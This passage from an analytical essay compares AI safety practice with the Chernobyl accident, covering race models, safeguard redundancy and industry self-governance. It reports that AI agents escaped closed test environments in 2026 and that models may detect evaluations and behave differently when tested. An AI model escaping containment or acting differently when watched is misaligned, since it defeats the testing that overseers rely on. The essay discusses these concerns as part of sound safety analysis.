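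Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay looks much like the model's last case, in which the leader uses its lead for safety work and stops when the lead is gone. If American companies are only a few months apart, a rule like this can't allow more than a few months of delay.

The model assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety level, while real companies overtake one another repeatedly and can change their procedures at any time. It also assumes that no regulator can intervene and that precautions always slow a team down. Its results therefore show the direction of the pressures' effects and are not forecasts of a real disaster.

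Han, Pereira and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, developers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe work and copy whichever strategy is doing well. Unsafe work is faster, but it can lead to a setback or to being caught. When the goal is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. Even then, individual and collective interests conflict only at some levels of risk. When the goal is far off, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict rules would do harm. How much regulation helps thus depends on how near the goal is, and the companies disagree about that.

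In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can be cautious without losing its place, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic asks people who join it because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, precautions can help a company recruit, which removes some of the advantage of cutting them. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 provides some support for this. But he has an obvious interest in the theory, and a company can copy a written framework more easily than it can match a competitor's delay.

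Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so rivals who follow its example will copy its speed along with precautions that are too weak.

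## How far does the comparison with AI development hold?

Commentators on AI often bring up Chernobyl. Many use the name for any disaster bad enough to change how governments and the public treat a technology, whatever its cause. Others compare how AI companies and nuclear engineers work, and only this comparison helps show whether people will follow a staged procedure when work is late.

### Chernobyl as a turning point

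Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He imagined an AI-powered attack on a power system that causes a massive brownout and disables the financial system or the grid for a long time. The disaster would not necessarily involve a nuclear accident, as Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*. Hinton thought the world could recover and that the shock might make its leaders take notice.

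A 2025 article in Just Security warned of the same sort of event for nearly the opposite reason. It defined a "Chernobyl moment" as a public backlash that could cripple AI development, and it recommended light but expert oversight to prevent one, including government testing of models and a central system for reporting incidents. According to the article, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. That figure compares two periods, so it can't separate the accident's effect from other changes, such as rising construction costs.

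Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part remotely in a mid-2026 conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Wired that almost everyone in the field agrees AI must not have its own Chernobyl moment. He did not specify what event would count as one, according to Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026). This vagueness probably makes agreement easier, since those who want more regulation and those who fear it can both hope to avoid such a moment.

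Chernobyl's political effects varied by country. Hinderstein writes that Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Public support also fell sharply in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, but she writes that phase-outs and bans did not take root there until after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Ukraine kept its reactors, which came to supply about half of its electricity, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy, quoted in Prospect's *The risk of nuclear disaster grows every day*. This variation is a reason to doubt predictions that an AI disaster would produce a particular policy.

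### Arguments from nuclear engineering

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls "iterative deployment", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

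Robinson objects that failures are inevitable under this approach and do more harm as the models become more capable. He attributed the summer's incidents, in which AI agents got out of closed test environments, to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". According to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report in Japan Today, he thinks AI companies should work like the aviation and nuclear industries, with several redundant safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that Robinson also wants "careful, time-consuming planning" before a release.

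Dyatlov's defence rested on much the same principle. But Chernobyl also shows how redundancy can fail. Unit 4 had several signals that could trigger a shutdown, but they all inserted the same control rods. A low operating reactivity margin (ORM) strengthened the steam feedback and made those rods dangerous, so a single condition increased the hazard and disabled the protection against it.

The effect of a shared weakness is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a system has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1000. Now suppose that one time in 50, some common condition disables them all:

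0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The system now fails about one time in 48. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would improve that only to about one in 50.

Robinson named a possible common condition for AI. Models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them, and may behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. A model that can recognise one test can probably recognise others, so five tests may give a developer much less than five tests' worth of protection. A proposal to add more layers is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the layers would fail separately.

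Akhil Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, that the way the nuclear industry governs itself provides a blueprint for AI companies. He calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another". If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission. He still considers government regulation essential, but he asks whether the companies can act on their own before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

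Nuclear operators have a strong reason to watch each other, because the public tends to hold an accident at one plant against all of them. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Hinderstein credits Chernobyl with prompting a worldwide equivalent, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. But most of those American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so telling a neighbour about a faulty valve did them little commercial harm. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so a company that shares a safety method may help a rival release its next model sooner.

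The American institute also worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. In the week of Robinson's essay, AFP reported that AI executives had met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. Those commitments resemble the institute's part of the arrangement but leave out the regulator. The Soviet system was closer to this, since the state that built and ran the reactors also supervised them.

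Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Chernobyl in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They use reactors as an example of engineering with very little room for error. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, develops the point by describing the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. The physicists let the radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, so it rose by a factor of about 16,000. They had predicted this behaviour in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with someone who piles up ten times as many uranium bricks as last time to see whether anything profitable happens.

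They put the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion at slightly more than half a percent. This is β, the share of neutrons released late. (The wording is loose, because a power reactor that passes β runs out of control but does not explode like a bomb.) Fermi's team stayed far from it. If the average neutron generation lasts 0.08 seconds, as in the earlier example, a doubling every 120 seconds requires k to exceed one by:

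0.693 × 0.08 / 120 ≈ 0.0005

That is about a fourteenth of β. The physicists knew where the limit was and stayed well below it, which AI developers can't yet do.

Chernobyl weakens the contrast, though, because it shows that nuclear engineers don't always understand their machines in advance. By 1986 physicists had more than 40 years of reactor theory behind them, yet the RBMK's designers still believed that a core without water would shut itself down. Five years after the explosion, the Abagyan group's three computer models still gave widely different figures for how far power should have risen. Sound neutron theory was not enough to predict how a large core would behave when it was partly poisoned by xenon and most of its control rods were out. This is no reason to think AI is safer, since AI developers start with less theory.

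### Do the particular failures match?

The operators of Unit 4 knew that 15 rods was the limit but not why it mattered, because the designers in Moscow had kept what they knew about the rods from the control room. AI companies, by contrast, publish their thresholds together with the dangers they are meant to guard against, and the people who write the rules often work beside the people who apply them. Robinson did both kinds of work at OpenAI. But nobody in AI, including the people who choose a threshold, can be sure that it lies on the safe side of the danger.

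The ORM matches better, because it was vital and arrived late. Between midnight and 01:22:30 it fell by at least 16 rods, or about one every five minutes on average. A figure that took 15 minutes to calculate would have been about three rods too high by the time anyone read it. The error equals the rate of change multiplied by the delay, so a slow measurement misleads people badly only when conditions are changing. Anthropic had the same problem when more powerful models became available before its laboratory trial of biological risk had ended.

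A second problem with AI tests is that, if Robinson is right about models that detect tests, a model may behave differently because it is being measured. A faster test could then still give the wrong answer. The computer at Chernobyl was slow, but measuring the reactor did not change how it behaved. Displaying the ORM in the control room largely solved the RBMK's problem, but publishing test scores more quickly would not solve this one.

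Engineers also relied on the AZ-5 system in conditions where nobody had tested it. They had calibrated the rods in new cores without xenon and measured the power coefficient only above half power. The online discussion *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* illustrates the general point with a car tested only on a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car may fail at high speed in cold rain, even if it is the only one on the road. When the conditions of use differ from the test conditions, engineers need to understand the system well enough to predict what will happen.

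AI developers face this gap with every new model, because a safeguard that worked on a weaker model may not work on its successor. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be a close parallel if the company had tried the closed environment only on less capable models and assumed it would still work. The clearer resemblance to Chernobyl is that the agents did the damage during a test meant to reveal danger, just as Unit 4 exploded during a test of a safety feature, and in both cases people treated the test as the careful part of the work.

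The decision to run the rundown at 200 MW(th) is harder to match in AI development. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic also replaced a condition that had become hard to meet when it dropped its commitment to pause. But Anthropic did so in a published revision, while Dyatlov and Akimov improvised partway through the job. Robinson's remark about speed and flexibility suggests that staff at AI companies do improvise, but it is a general remark and does not identify a test whose conditions someone changed halfway through.

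### Rivals, theory and time

Unit 4 had no competitors. The state set targets for electricity and the Kiev grid controller could hold the reactor at half power for nine hours, but no other plant stood to gain if the staff abandoned their test. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team cuts its precautions only to get ahead of another team, so a team with no rivals takes full precautions. Chernobyl is a counterexample to any broader claim that people will keep taking precautions once a race is over, because habit, ignorance and a wish to finish were enough to make the staff abandon theirs. Since Unit 4 had no competitors, the accident provides no evidence about how much extra risk competition adds, which is the main thing people want to know about AI.

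The reactor's designers also had a more settled science to work with than AI developers do. By 1983 they had measured the effects of single rods and small groups of rods, and their field had agreed on the equations for neutrons. A calculation for the whole core would have been difficult and perhaps inaccurate, but they knew what to calculate. AI developers have no accepted formula for converting a biology test score into a probability of harm. Robinson complained that the industry has not even defined alignment.

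In March, the New Lines Institute (2026) made the related criticism that language models were scoring higher on benchmarks without a matching improvement in reliability or performance guarantees, and that machine learning therefore remained unfit for safety-critical systems. Models have become much more capable since then, but the institute's criticism was about reliability and guarantees. A model that succeeds at harder tasks still comes without a stated failure rate of the kind engineers expect for an aircraft part.

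This difference makes a staged procedure for AI harder to design and easier to abandon. Someone who wants to exceed a limit based on an agreed calculation has to find a mistake in the calculation, but if the limit is based on judgement, a new judgement made under pressure can seem just as sound as the original one. The staff of Unit 4 were in much the same position because they had only a number without the reason for it, although the reason could have been explained.

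The reactor exploded within seconds of someone pressing AZ-5, too quickly for a meeting or an outside inspector to help. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers have paused it several times, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to ask whether to continue. The decisions that mattered at Chernobyl came before those last seconds. The staff had 55 minutes between the collapse of power and the start of the test, and they spent them getting the reactor ready.

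Slow development is also less reassuring if the failure is hard to notice. Chernobyl's operators knew within moments that something terrible had happened, even if they did not understand it. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere might be in wide use before anyone noticed the problem.

A more fundamental disagreement is over whether a failure would leave a second chance. The Soviet Union lost one reactor, learned what was wrong with the rods and repaired its other reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a comparable chance with superintelligence. In his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares controlling superintelligence, as they see it, to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and if they have overlooked something, they lose the craft. By contrast, people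 survive Hinton's imagined brownout and learn from it, much as they did from Chernobyl.

If the first serious AI failures are recoverable, trial and error could continue for a while, though the failures would do increasing damage. If the first one is unrecoverable, experience with smaller failures would not be enough unless it carried over to the larger case. Robinson's argument does not depend on which is true, because he thinks the harm from failure is already growing too fast for OpenAI's method.

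Both industries have kept secrets, but from different people. Hinderstein writes that Soviet authorities suppressed what specialists knew about the RBMK's instability at low power and withheld it from the reactor's operators. The AI companies have disclosed several embarrassing incidents, and employees who disagree with them can resign and publish essays, as Robinson did. These companies mostly keep information from outsiders, such as evaluators who get limited access and a few days to work. Chernobyl's staff could not have told an outsider about the rods because they did not know themselves, whereas an AI company's staff may know a good deal that outsiders are unable to check.

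### Is one accident a good guide?

Chernobyl is famous for its consequences, which is a poor reason to choose it as a model for another industry. Investigators have also described it in such detail that a writer can find a parallel for almost any complaint about AI, including haste, secrecy, bad design, weak regulators and obedient staff. Four matches picked from a list of 30 features are weak evidence that the two cases are alike.

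Hinderstein warned in April 2026 that there are "risks to overindexing on the 1986 accident" even within nuclear power. The few remaining RBMKs have safety upgrades, and newer reactors have passive features that rely on physics rather than a person to act in an emergency. Her warning applies mostly to the engineering, and if that is an unreliable guide to other reactors, it should be a worse guide to software. In the same article, she finds some of Chernobyl's organisational failures at Fukushima, where a natural disaster struck a plant of a different design in a different political system. She lists decisions that lacked transparency, known safety problems that nobody had fixed, and weak enforcement by the regulator.

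Plokhy has given a similar reply. According to Prospect, he wrote *Atoms and Ashes*, a history of nuclear disasters, in response to questions about his earlier book on Chernobyl, and wanted to show that mismanagement and neglect of risk were not unique to that plant. *Challenger* and Davis-Besse show similar failures outside the Soviet Union. Because the organisational pattern recurs, the comparison with AI need not rest on Chernobyl alone.

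A collection of disasters still leaves out the occasions when people behaved in the same way and nothing happened. Suppose that people departed from procedure before nine out of ten disasters. If they also do so in eight out of ten uneventful operations, a departure makes disaster only about twice as likely:

(0.9 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.2) ≈ 2.3

If they do so in only one out of ten uneventful operations, a departure makes disaster 81 times as likely:

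(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 81

Kazachkov recalled that his shift often ran with fewer rods than the rules required, which suggests that departures from this limit, at least, were common on ordinary days. Finding out how common similar departures are in AI development would require the companies' records of releases that caused no harm, including how much of the planned testing they completed before each one.
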